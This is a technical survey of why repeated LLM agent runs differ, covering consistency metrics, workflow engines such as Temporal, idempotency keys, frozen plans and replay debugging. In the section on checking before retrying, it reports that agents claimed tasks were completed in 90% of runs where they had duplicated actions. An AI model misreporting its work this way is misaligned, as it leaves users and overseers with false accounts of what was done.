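Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that are difficult for current models, so the agents might be more consistent on everyday work. But the researchers also replaced runs that hit the step or output limit, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5, which may have hidden some of the variation.

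Clearer instructions can make repeated runs more consistent. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents reconstruct a circuit by experimenting with its pins. Two attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 at the same task differed by 16.0 points on average without guidance about the circuit's function, and by 7.1 with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the difference fell from 15.4 points to 11.0.

### Separating arithmetic from the environment

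At temperature zero, two of Bjarnason and colleagues' runs could still differ because of the engine's arithmetic or the environment, and their study design can't separate these causes. In the Django example, the runs split before the agent had run any command, so with identical prompts the difference must have come from inference. The median splits at tokens 32 and 56 suggest that this is common. But the environment may add differences later, such as when a test times out on a busy machine. Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, adjusted the time, processor power and memory for its tasks in version 4.0 and reports less noise as a result of fewer timeouts and errors.

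A crossed experiment would vary the two causes independently:

| | Environment held fixed | Environment free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic engine with a fixed seed | Runs should be identical | Differences start in the environment |
| Ordinary engine at temperature zero | Differences start in the arithmetic | Either can cause differences |

The separate effects may not add up to the combined effect. For example, a rounding difference might lead an agent to run a slower set of tests, which times out only when the machine is busy.

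The deterministic engine would need batch-invariant kernels, or something equivalent, and the same hardware and software throughout. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends first repeating runs with nothing changed, then ignoring any effect smaller than the differences between those runs. The experimenter would also need several seeds, since a single seed might give an unusual trajectory.

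Each run needs a fresh copy of the same files and programs, a simulated clock, no outside network and enough computing power to avoid chance timeouts, so that the environment stays fixed even when the agent issues a new command. Shi and colleagues restored their business software to the same starting state before every run, but the best score from three attempts still averaged about eight points higher than the score from one.

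The experiment would also need many runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, did something similar on a smaller scale by regrading the finished programs from three GPT-6 Astra runs. Variation in the grading accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, and the agent's search accounted for the rest. But with only three runs, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two variances was 0.07 to 3.30, too wide to tell which was larger.

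*ContractBench* (2026) comes close to testing an ordinary engine in a fixed environment. It uses a simulated clock, seeds for every random element, fixed model versions and temperature zero. Eight of its 33 tasks produced most of the variation between runs, typically tasks where the agent had to act before a deadline or stay within a limit on requests. The other 25 were almost deterministic. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also fixes the tools' behaviour but samples at a temperature of 1, so the variation in its results comes from the random draws as well as the arithmetic.

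Outside researchers would have trouble running the deterministic half of the experiment on the newest closed models, because they can't choose the provider's kernels or control which other requests share a batch. They would have to use models with public weights on their own machines.

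## Agents given tools that always answer the same way

Some of the variation between a coding agent's runs may come from timeouts and other changes in its environment. Abel Yagubyan ruled this out in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by giving agents ten simulated tools, such as an inbox, a calendar and a calculator, that always return the same answer to the same call. Any difference between two runs of a task therefore had to start with the model's plan. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs.

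Perfectly repeatable tools did not make the agents reliable. By the study's own criteria, 23% of the runs failed.

### The same tools with different arguments

Yagubyan compares runs in two ways. Tool-sequence similarity looks at the names of the tools, in order. For two runs with the lists of names s and s′, it is

1 − d(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

where |s| is the length of a list and d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. Suppose an agent searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event in one run, but skips the contact in another. One deletion separates the lists and the longer one has three names, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

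Argument consistency looks at calls in the same position in both runs. If f and f′ are the sets of arguments with their values, it is

|f ∩ f′| / |f ∪ f′|

or the number of arguments the calls share, divided by the number of distinct ones in the two calls together. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different text share two out of four, so they score 0.5.

Averaged over all pairs of runs, tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69.

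| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

The agents probably choose tools more consistently than they fill in arguments, but the size of the gap means little because the two are measured on different scales. One extra call near the start of a run lowers tool-sequence similarity slightly, but it also moves every later call out of position, which can reduce argument consistency to zero for the rest of the run.

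Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On these, tool-sequence similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.79 and argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52. Yagubyan concludes that developers gain more consistency from clearer requests than from a different model. However, he measures the effect of vagueness in standard deviations and the effect of the model as a share of the variance. On the second measure, vagueness explains about 9% of the variance in argument consistency and the choice of model 8%. For tool sequences, the shares are about 6% and 15%. Clearer requests may still be the better option, but only because they are easier to make than a change of model.

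Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two calls. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could compare just those two calls with a reference run. But the runs were short, averaging 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so the first two calls made up most of a typical run. An agent that makes fifty calls has many more chances to diverge after the second call.

### Whether varying arguments are harmless

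Stable tool sequences were associated with success. Combinations of model and task whose tool sequences had a similarity of at least 0.90 were correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency had almost no correlation with success (0.12), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

That conclusion depends on his scoring, which ignored most differences between arguments and so could hardly show that they matter. A run counted as correct if it used the required tools, certain arguments matched loose patterns, and the final reply matched another pattern. One task was to email Alice that a meeting had moved to 3pm. The message had to go to an address beginning with "alice@" and contain "3pm", so a message that the 3pm meeting was cancelled would pass. For a task about the value of a shop's electronics stock, the published criteria require the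 right product category and a numeric result. For a vague request about tomorrow's meetings, any use of the calendar tool was enough.

The same rubric favours tool sequences. If an agent leaves out a required tool in three of ten runs, those three fail automatically, and the omission also lowers the similarity between runs.

The correlation of 0.12 also does not rule out a link. Judging by the reported p-values, it was calculated from about 75 combinations of model and task, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.34. That interval includes the correlation of 0.32 that Yagubyan found for tool sequences.

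Even with a perfect rubric, argument consistency would count a wrong amount and a reworded reason as one difference each. Suppose two agents each handle the refund for order A173 ten times, and each refund call has an order number, an amount and a reason. Agent A refunds $40 nine times and $4,000 once, always with the same reason. Agent B always refunds $40 but words the reason differently every time. Both have a tool-sequence similarity of 1. Agent A's argument consistency is 0.9, because 36 of the 45 pairs of runs match fully and the other nine score 0.5. Agent B's is 0.5. Agent A is therefore rated more consistent, even though it overpaid by $3,960 in one run.

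In most office tasks, agents probably vary like B far more often than like A, which would explain the weak correlation. But a single wrong amount or recipient can do more harm than all the other variation combined. The mistaken Acme order had the same tool sequence as the correct one. Rabanser and colleagues looked for rule violations by 15 models in a simulated airline's customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common.

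The arguments an agent passes to its tools can also change what it finds. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes an agent that answers business questions from company databases. On 41 of 50 questions, it used different tables or interpreted the query differently between runs, so a manager might get one plausible answer today and another tomorrow.

### What counts as the same run

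The financial agents that Khatchadourian studied also worked with simulated tools. He analysed 2,957 runs on two invented tasks: deciding what to do about suspicious transactions and about faulty data records. Two runs can agree on the final decision, the set of tools used, the order of the tools, their arguments, or their results. Runs that use the same tools in the same order can still reach different decisions, as happened with GPT-OSS 20B on three transactions where the tool sequence never varied.

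The table gives the share of cases in which all three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed.

| What had to match | Suspicious transactions | Faulty records |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 82% | 84% |
| Set of tools | 100% | 56% |
| Tools in order | 44% | 26% |

For the transactions, the agent used the same tools in every run. Only their order or how often it called them changed, which may not matter. For the faulty records, the agent made a lookup or took an action in some runs that it left out in others.

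These percentages also depend on the number of runs. For the earlier example of an agent that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the probability that all of k independent runs agree is

0.9^k + 0.1^k

The first term is the chance that every run gives the common answer, and the second is the chance that every run gives the rare one. The table compares this measure of agreement with two others for the same agent.

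| Runs | All runs agree | Average share giving the most common answer | Average share of matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 73% | 91% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 82% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 82% |

Khatchadourian ran commercial models three times per case and models on his own machines eight times. The two groups' rates of full agreement therefore aren't comparable, and the commercial models look more consistent than they should.

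The same runs can produce different agreement rates depending on the formula. Khatchadourian's two papers report the agreement of Claude Sonnet 4's tool sequences on the faulty records as 26% and 67.3%, and both figures are correct. Across the 50 cases, each run three times, all three sequences matched in 13, only two matched in 25, and none matched in 12. The 26% is the share of cases in which all three matched, while the 67.3% is the average share of a case's runs that followed its most common sequence.

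### When the software supplies the agreement

Case DQ-001 shows how the surrounding software can create agreement. All three runs quarantined the trade, which had a negative price, but only the first escalated it. The escalation was that run's last call, while the other two runs ended with a third lookup of earlier fixes.

Each run contains exactly five calls, and the software stopped the agent after five turns. If the agent made one call per turn, it had no turn left to announce a decision. When the software couldn't find a decision in the model's text, it filled in the default for this task, "quarantine". The records don't show which decisions were defaults and which were the model's own, so the repeated label may have come from the deterministic software rather than the model.

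This might have happened often. Khatchadourian (2026) reports in *DFAH-Bench* that "quarantine" was the most common result for 49 of the 50 faulty records. He wrote the cases to call for a mix of three decisions, and the spread of his intended answers implies that no single decision is right for more than about 60% of them. The agent, or the default, must then have been wrong on at least a third of the cases, although no independent expert has checked the intended answers.

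For the same paper, he repeated the experiment in July 2026 with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. This time the software recorded arguments and results, allowed eight turns, and treated a missing decision as missing. Each model handled 100 cases three times. The results leave out ten cases that had an incomplete run. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common version.

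| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools and arguments | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Results of the calls | 54.3% | 56.9% |

Adding arguments to the comparison reveals much more variation in newer models too, as Yagubyan found with models from 2024 and 2025. Some of this variation had no effect on what the agent learned, since Claude Sonnet 5's results agreed more often than its arguments did, but most of the disagreement remained.

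In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time, but only two of the runs found a precedent for doing so. In the first run, its search for earlier fixes returned nothing. In the other two, it used a slightly different search term and found a record of 50 similar cases, all of which had gone to a human.

Agents can be much more repeatable when the task leaves them less choice. Khatchadourian also gave two smaller models a job that always required the same four lookups. In every case with complete data, both models produced exactly the same decision, arguments and results in all eight runs.

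All of these comparisons assume that the record is complete. To test what happens when it isn't, Khatchadourian took 48 runs whose records agreed perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each record, then all of the calls. Agreement stayed at 100% both times, because the records being compared were missing the same calls. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only half of the records, since the tools in the other half were optional. Comparing each record with a separate log, which another part of the software had written as each call finished, caught every deletion.

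### Agreeing with itself and being wrong

The clearest example of consistent error comes from another experiment in *DFAH-Bench*. Two models acted as gates, deciding whether a bank's agent could carry out a proposed action. One was a general language model that wrote out its decision, and the other was a specialised model that picked a category. Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations in which explicit rules determined the right answer, and presented each one three times.

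The specialised gate was more consistent than the general model. On average, 98.7% of its answers to a situation matched its most common one, compared with 93.1% for the general model. But it gave the right answer only 54.5% of the time, while the general model did so 82.6% of the time. It gave the same wrong answer all three times in 46 situations, compared with nine for the general model. Not all of these errors would be dangerous, since the specialised gate never approved an action that the rules forbade. But it approved 36 of 108 requests that lacked necessary evidence, and blocked 40 of 107 that it should have allowed.

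Consistency is still correlated with correctness. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using search tools over a fixed collection of texts. When an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions across the ten attempts, it was right on 82% to 87% of questions, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, it was right on 41% to 65%. Hard questions explain part of the gap, because they cause both errors and variation. Among questions that most models found easy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no more accurate when it was consistent.

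Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The agents were consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. These cases made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 70B, which varied much more. Errors from a more repeatable agent can thus be harder for its user to notice.

Mehta found that taking a majority vote among three repeated runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, to 87–88%, for three of the models, but they left about 40% to 45% of the questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, improved by about one point.

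Coding agents make consistent mistakes too. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 was consistent but wrong on 19 of 50 programming tasks and Llama 4 on 33, often converging on the same faulty repair. Failures aren't usually as uniform as successes, though. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), pairs of successful runs on customer-service tasks scored 0.95 for consistency, while pairs of failed runs scored 0.40.

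*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, asked each question with two different sets of documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. For the other models the ratio was between 3.0 and 6.8. The paper attributes most errors to stable false beliefs. But random errors can also produce a high ratio when some questions are harder than others. Suppose an agent guesses on a tenth of the questions, getting half of those wrong, and gets 1% of the rest wrong. Even if its errors on the two versions of each question were independent, the ratio would be about 12.

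When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, asking a different model doesn't necessarily reveal the mistake. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested whether models kept their answers when a question changed in form but not in meaning. They were consistent and wrong in 5.24% of 23,170 observations, and 159 of the items caused this in more than one model.

### Separate scores for consistency and safety

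Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on airline customer service tasks and on general questions from GAIA. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and measured whether the outcome repeated and how similar the mix and order of actions were from run to run. In the airline tasks, agents scored 0.82 to 0.89 for the mix and 0.70 to 0.79 for the order. The airline's tools are simulated, but another model plays the customer, so not all of the variation comes from the agent.

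An agent's consistency is a poor predictor of its accuracy. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent solved 80.8% of its tasks and another 32.1%, but both had an overall consistency of 0.76. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

Greater consistency also doesn't always mean greater safety. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which combines the results from both benchmarks, the agent with the lowest safety score, 0.77, had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. It succeeded in 16.7% of its attempts and broke a rule in about a third of its tasks. The agent with the least consistent outcomes, at 0.55, had a safety score of 0.95. These safety scores are approximate because GPT-4o judged which actions broke the rules and how serious each violation was.

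Recent models break the rules much less often than older ones, but their outcomes are hardly more consistent. Developers can evidently reduce violations without first making their agents repeatable.

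## Workflow engines that record what the model said

A model may plan differently each time it receives the same request, but software can store each plan as soon as the model produces it. Workflow engines do this so that a long-running program can survive a crash, a technique programmers call durable execution. If an agent's machine fails after an hour of work on a customer's case, starting over means repeating every model call, and the agent might make different decisions after already acting on the earlier ones. With a workflow engine, another machine can continue the run from the stored decisions.

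Temporal (2025), which makes one of these engines, reports that OpenAI's web-based coding agent Codex runs on it. Temporal's *Durable AI* lists plug-ins for a dozen agent frameworks and development kits, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Commands and events

A developer divides a Temporal program into a workflow and activities. The workflow is code that determines what happens next, such as a loop that gets an action from the model, runs the matching tool and repeats. Activities do work whose results can vary, such as calling the model or a payment service. Pydantic's *Durable Execution with Temporal* describes an agent framework that makes this division automatically. The framework runs model requests and tool calls as activities and keeps the agent's loop in the workflow.

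The workflow requests work by issuing commands, such as "schedule this activity" or "start a timer". Temporal's server stores each command as an event, and stores the activity's result as another event when it arrives. The list of events, called the event history, is in a database, so it survives if a machine fails.

Only the workflow has to be deterministic. Temporal's *Workflow Determinism* defines this as producing the same sequence of commands given the same history. For a workflow W that does one thing at a time, with input x and results r_1 to r_k so far, the next command is

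c_{k+1} = W(x, r_1, …, r_k)

The model's answers are among the results r, so they count as inputs. An agent can therefore choose different tools in every run and still meet the requirement.

According to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*, after a crash another machine fetches the history and runs the workflow again from its first line, with the original input. Temporal compares each command with the event at the same place in the history. If they match, the activity doesn't run again, and the workflow receives the stored result. Once the history runs out, commands take effect as usual.

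The comparison fails if the workflow contains something random. In one of Temporal's examples, a workflow draws a random number and pauses for four hours if the number is 50 or more. The first time, it draws 84 and starts a timer. During the replay, it draws 14 and goes on to the next activity, but the history has a timer at that point. Temporal stops the replay with an error because the rest of the history no longer applies. To avoid this, developers use Temporal's own functions for random numbers and the time, which return the same values during a replay.

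Comparing the program's whole memory would be a stricter test, but Temporal would have to copy the memory after every step, which the company considers impractical.

### A crash during a refund

Suppose a customer complains, the model answers "refund order 17" with an amount of $40, and the workflow schedules the payment. Slightly simplified, the history looks like this:

| Event | Content |
|---|---|
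| 1 | Workflow started, with the customer's message |
| 2 | Activity scheduled: ask the model |
| 3 | Activity completed: "refund order 17", $40 |
| 4 | Activity scheduled: refund $40 for order 17 |
| 5 | Activity completed: refund paid |

If the machine fails just after event 5, it doesn't finish its current task within the time limit (ten seconds by default), so Temporal gives the task to another machine. The workflow starts again from the top. Its command to ask the model matches event 2, so it receives "refund order 17" from event 3 without another model call. Its payment command matches event 4, so it receives the confirmation from event 5 without a second payment. The next command, to email the customer, has no matching event, so it takes effect.

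Now suppose the machine crashes slightly earlier, after the payment service has sent the $40 but before the machine can report it. The history then ends at event 4. Temporal cannot detect the crash directly, so it waits until the activity's time limit has passed and runs the activity again with the same arguments. The customer receives another $40. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes this case and warns that it can cause duplicate charges.

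A cleverer recovery rule would not solve the problem, because the history also ends at event 4 if the machine died before the payment service received the request:

| Before the crash | Refunds if the engine retries | Refunds if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | 1 | 0 |
| The service paid the refund | 2 | 1 |

A rule that uses only the history must do the same thing in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Recording the payment as complete before making it doesn't help, since a crash in between would leave the customer without a refund and the history with a false entry. The payment and the history are in separate systems, so a crash can come after one has changed and before the other has.

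Developers can choose whether to risk an activity running more than once or not at all. By default, Temporal retries an activity until it succeeds, so it runs at least once. Tenzer and Smith (2024), in *What is idempotency?*, explain that limiting an activity to one attempt makes it run at most once. AWS offers a similar choice in its durable execution software and states that neither option guarantees exactly one run. Temporal does guarantee that the workflow will observe the activity as completed exactly once, but the activity may still have run twice and issued the customer two refunds.

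### Giving each payment a key

The solution is to make a repeated request harmless. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's address is idempotent, but adding $40 to an account is not.

A payment service can make refunds idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended refund. When a request arrives, the service looks for its key in a database. If the key is new, the service stores it and issues the refund; otherwise, it doesn't issue another. With a key, retrying leads to exactly one refund in both rows of the table.

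This works because the service can store the key and move the money in a single database transaction, so a crash cannot leave one done without the other. In Tenzer and Smith's example, one transaction adds the key to a table and reduces the account balance.

The key must be the same on every attempt. Temporal suggests combining the workflow run ID with the activity ID, because both stay the same across retries and together they are unique to that activity. But such a key only prevents duplicates of one activity. If the model asks for the same refund twice in a run, the two requests are separate activities with different keys, and the service pays both. The same can happen if a customer double-clicks a button and starts two workflows. Tenzer and Smith therefore recommend creating the key as close as possible to where the request originates, such as in the customer's browser.

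### Checking before retrying

If a service doesn't accept keys, an agent or engine could check whether the refund went through before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this can't always work. Suppose a request times out at time t₀. In one case it is lost, and in the other it is merely slow and takes effect at t₀ + δ. Any method that reliably completes the task in the first case must send the request again within some time T. Let λ be the longest time before a completed refund becomes visible to someone who checks. If

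δ > T + λ

then every check up to the retry gives the same answer in both cases. The method also retries in the second case, and the customer gets two refunds.

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing and email. When a write had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way.

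Waiting before the check helps if the delay is short and predictable. In another test, four models ran with delays of 40 seconds to two hours. The table shows how often they completed each action exactly once and the average simulated time per run.

| Method | Exactly once | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own judgement | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
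| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Software attaches keys | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

When every service accepted keys and agents had to attach them, the agents did so in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate across all tested faults fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on retry. In one set of runs, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

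A workflow engine can avoid both of these mistakes because it can compute the key from stored IDs the same way every time, without input from the model. Here a deterministic executor does make harm less likely, as long as the service checks the key.

Without idempotency keys, an engine's automatic retries can duplicate actions. When Li added software that retried failed requests without telling the model, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Temporal's default retries create the same risk for any tool that isn't idempotent. Users may not notice, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with duplicated actions.

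### What recovery guarantees

If the workflow code is deterministic and still compatible with the history, then after a crash the workflow issues the recorded commands in the same order and receives the recorded results until the history ends. After that, it makes new calls to the model and tools.

The guarantee applies only once the model's answer is in the history. If the machine crashes after the model returns "refund order 17" but before event 3 records it, Temporal calls the model again and may get "escalate to a human" instead. This is harmless when the model call is its own activity, because the workflow hasn't acted on the lost answer.

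Putting the model call and the payment in the same activity can do harm. An activity that fails partway restarts from its beginning, so the model might choose a refund of $40 the first time and $60 on the retry. Even an idempotency key might not solve this. According to Li, the payment company Stripe rejects a repeated key if the other details have changed, so the customer would keep the $40 while the agent received an error for the $60. Temporal recommends splitting such work into smaller activities.

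The guarantee doesn't imply that a fresh run would produce the same plan. Diagrid's *How does Catalyst achieve verifiability for steps that involve non-deterministic model responses?* describes a competing product that signs each model answer as it arrives, and states that the record "proves provenance, not repeatability". The guarantee also doesn't improve the plan. If the customer's order was number 71 and the model wrote 17, the engine will recover from the crash and use a key to ensure that it refunds the wrong order exactly once.

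Some of Temporal's marketing promises more than its technical documentation does. The company's 2025 article claims that workflows resume "without duplicating work", and *Durable AI* says that agents continue exactly where they left off. Both claims are true of activities whose results are in the history, but *Activity Definition* says that any other activity may run again.

The article gives a good example of harm that recovery prevents. An agent books flights for a ski trip to Whistler in Canada, then crashes while looking for a hotel. Restarted from scratch, it books flights to Japan. If it instead resumed from a history that included the first booking, it would go on looking for a hotel in Whistler. Durable execution thus protects against a run that contradicts its own earlier actions, a real danger when the planner is random.

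### When the code changes before the replay

A workflow may wait days for a human's approval, and a developer may change its code in the meantime. If the new code issues its commands in a different order, the replay stops with an error. By default, Temporal keeps retrying the replay until someone fixes the code.

Other changes cause no error, because Temporal matches an activity by its type and ID and doesn't compare its arguments or result. Suppose a developer changes the refund workflow to deduct a $5 fee, and a run that has already refunded $40 resumes with the new code. The code computes a refund of $35, but the command still matches event 4, so the workflow receives the recorded confirmation of the $40 refund. If the code uses its own figure in the email, the customer reads that the shop refunded $35 when it refunded $40.

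This matters more when a model writes the workflow itself. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) studies a system in which a model writes a short program to produce images or videos and repairs the program when it fails. In a test on Temporal, the repair changed the prompt for an image that the first attempt had already produced. Temporal's standard recovery reported success but returned the image for the old prompt. In another test, the fourth image failed because the program specified an unsupported size. The repaired program specified a valid size, but replaying it against the old history returned the recorded failure.

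An operator can reset the workflow to an earlier point, which discards the later results and runs those activities again. This let the second repair succeed, but when many calls run in parallel, a reset can repeat many that had already succeeded. When one of 32 calls had failed, a reset brought the total to 64. Jiang and colleagues' own system needed 33 because it reuses each successful result separately.

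Their system also stores a fingerprint of each call's arguments and stops if a repaired program makes the same call with different arguments. In 20 test programs, they told the model to change a brand colour that a completed call had already used. The fingerprint check caught all 20 changes, while an engine that only replays would have returned the old result each time. But the check sometimes rejects harmless edits, such as moving a call into a separate function.

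Temporal's remedy is versioning, which lets developers either keep machines on the old code for runs that started on it or add a branch so that old runs follow the old path and new runs follow the new one. This prevents mismatches, but a run that started with a faulty workflow may then also finish with it. Changes to the format of stored data can also cause problems. Pydantic warns that if a new version of a program requires a field that older records lack, the program may be unable to read them.

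### Reusing one plan without the model

Temporal stores a plan to finish the run that produced it. *Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the LOOP Skill Engine, which instead stores a plan for reuse in tasks that repeat on a schedule, such as logging the weather in Beijing every half hour.

A model carries out the task once while LOOP records its tool calls, which get the time, query a weather service, and write the result to a file. LOOP then puts placeholders where the values should change, starting with the longest match so that it replaces "Beijing, sunny, 25C" as a whole and not just "Beijing". From then on, it runs the same steps with new values and never calls the model. Wang and colleagues call this replay, but unlike a Temporal replay, it calls the tools again.

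In 100 repetitions of one recorded plan, the tools, their order and the names of their arguments were always the same. For a three-step weather task, the average time fell from 7.82 to 0.90 seconds. By the paper's calculation, a task run every half hour would use 1,050 tokens in its first month instead of 720,000, and a daily task would use 1,050 instead of 15,000.

The paper's title also promises 99% success, but none of its experiments measures how often a task produced the right result. The claim rests on a formula. If the first run is correct with probability p, the probability that all K runs are correct is

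p × 1^(K−1) = p

But like the fixed planner in the trading example, a frozen plan concentrates the errors without reducing their expected number. With p = 0.98 and 1,440 runs a month, the expected number is about 29 errors a month, whether the plan is frozen or the model makes a new plan for each run.

Freezing the plan can reduce that number because it makes review practical. A person can read three steps once, but not 1,440 plans a month. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten bad plans and someone replaces them with good ones, the expected number of errors falls to about three. LOOP's automatic check is much weaker. It rejects a recording that contains an error message, uses a certain file-editing tool or never writes a file, but it would accept a plan that logs the weather for the wrong city. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a poor but valid first run becomes permanent.

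The 1 in the formula assumes that a correct plan stays correct. If there is a probability d in each period that something in the environment changes and breaks the plan, the chance that it still works after n periods is

(1 − d)^n

At 1% a week, this is only 59% after a year.

LOOP handles such changes poorly. When it can't record or validate a plan, it goes back to the model. But when a step of a stored plan fails, it logs the error and retries the same plan at the next scheduled time. If the weather service has moved to a new address, the task will fail every half hour until someone intervenes. LOOP also doesn't check what the tools return, so if the service switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, it will record 77 degrees in Beijing without reporting an error. Wang and colleagues suggest checking outputs and re-recording the plan from time to time.

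Stored plans for websites can become outdated even faster. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) examines recorded procedures that identify buttons by temporary numbers. The page may assign new numbers after the first click, so the next step fails or presses the wrong button. A live model avoids this by reading the page before each action.

Old procedures can hurt an agent's performance after a software update. *SKILL.nb* (2026) tested web agents on 180 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. All methods did better on newer versions of GitLab when they started fresh. But agents that relied on memories from version 15 did worse after the upgrade, except those using the paper's own method.

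One solution is to keep the plan fixed but check its assumptions every time it runs. *Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (2026) attaches conditions to each stored procedure, such as "the orders page is open". If a condition fails, the system discards the procedure and asks the model for a new plan, so the model's randomness returns only when the old plan has stopped working.

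*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) compares several recordings of a task to separate the necessary steps from retries and detours. For money requests on a simulated version of the payment app Venmo, this reduced 34 calls to 11. The resulting program passed 15 of 21 tests on examples left out of the recordings. The failures came from a case that needed a step missing from all the other recordings, which the program escalated instead of guessing. For another task, the recordings didn't determine what an irreversible step should do, so TraceCompiler produced no program.

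## Replaying failed runs to find and repair the cause

A stored run can also help an engineer find out why an agent failed. Programmers already debug ordinary software this way. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla. While a program runs, rr records everything that could differ the next time, mainly the results the program gets from the operating system and the exact timing of interruptions. During a replay, rr runs the program's own instructions again and supplies the recorded results. If a bug that appears once in a thousand runs occurs in a recorded run, it will appear in every replay of that run. To keep parallel threads from racing each other for the same memory, rr runs only one thread at a time. It slowed programs that do little in parallel by less than a factor of two.

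### Holding the first part of a run fixed

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven agents pass work to each other. Its tool, SymTrace, stores every model request and answer, and every tool call and result. It also stores the task, the starting state, the settings, the order of events, and a graph of the dependencies between events.

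To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents' software from the beginning and returns stored results, much as Temporal does after a crash. Its matching is stricter than Temporal's because it compares the full content of each call as well as its position, and it stops at the first difference. At a step chosen in advance, it can add a correction to the model's request, and from there on all calls are live.

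Suppose the shop's agent looks up order A173, reads the refund policy and then refunds the wrong amount. If an engineer replays the recorded steps up to the refund and runs the agent live from there, the agent starts with the same lookup and policy text every time. In a full rerun, it might never open the policy, and she would learn little about the original mistake from a correct refund.

Luan and colleagues name four conditions for the replayed part to match the original. First, the task, starting state, code and settings must not change. Second, between calls, the agents' software must be deterministic given the results it has received, so it can't pick the next agent at random. Third, the record must contain every model answer, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run, so a program can't read a clock without recording the value. Fourth, SymTrace must check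 each call before returning a stored result, then compare the rebuilt step with a fingerprint of the original.

A replay doesn't repeat what the original run did to the outside world. If the agent created a return label, SymTrace supplies the stored confirmation, but the test system contains no label. The live part of the run may then fail to find the label unless the engineer has restored the right state.

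### Why replay doesn't always reproduce the failure

Luan and colleagues ran three systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) on 200 web tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. For each failure, three people independently marked the earliest step with a repairable error, and a fourth person made the final choice. The first three agreed on the step in 74% of cases.

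The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure with three full reruns and three replays that switched to live execution at the marked step. Another model judged whether the same failure had happened again.

| Method | Attempts that reproduced the failure | Failures reproduced in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | 67.97% | 41.42% |
| Replay up to the marked step | 80.78% | 52.43% |

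SymTrace rebuilt the first part of the run exactly in all 1,608 replays, so the shortfall comes from what happened afterwards. The marked step runs live, so the model may avoid the original mistake or make a different one. In one task, three replays with identical beginnings ended in three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but rejected it in the replay because it had received too many requests.

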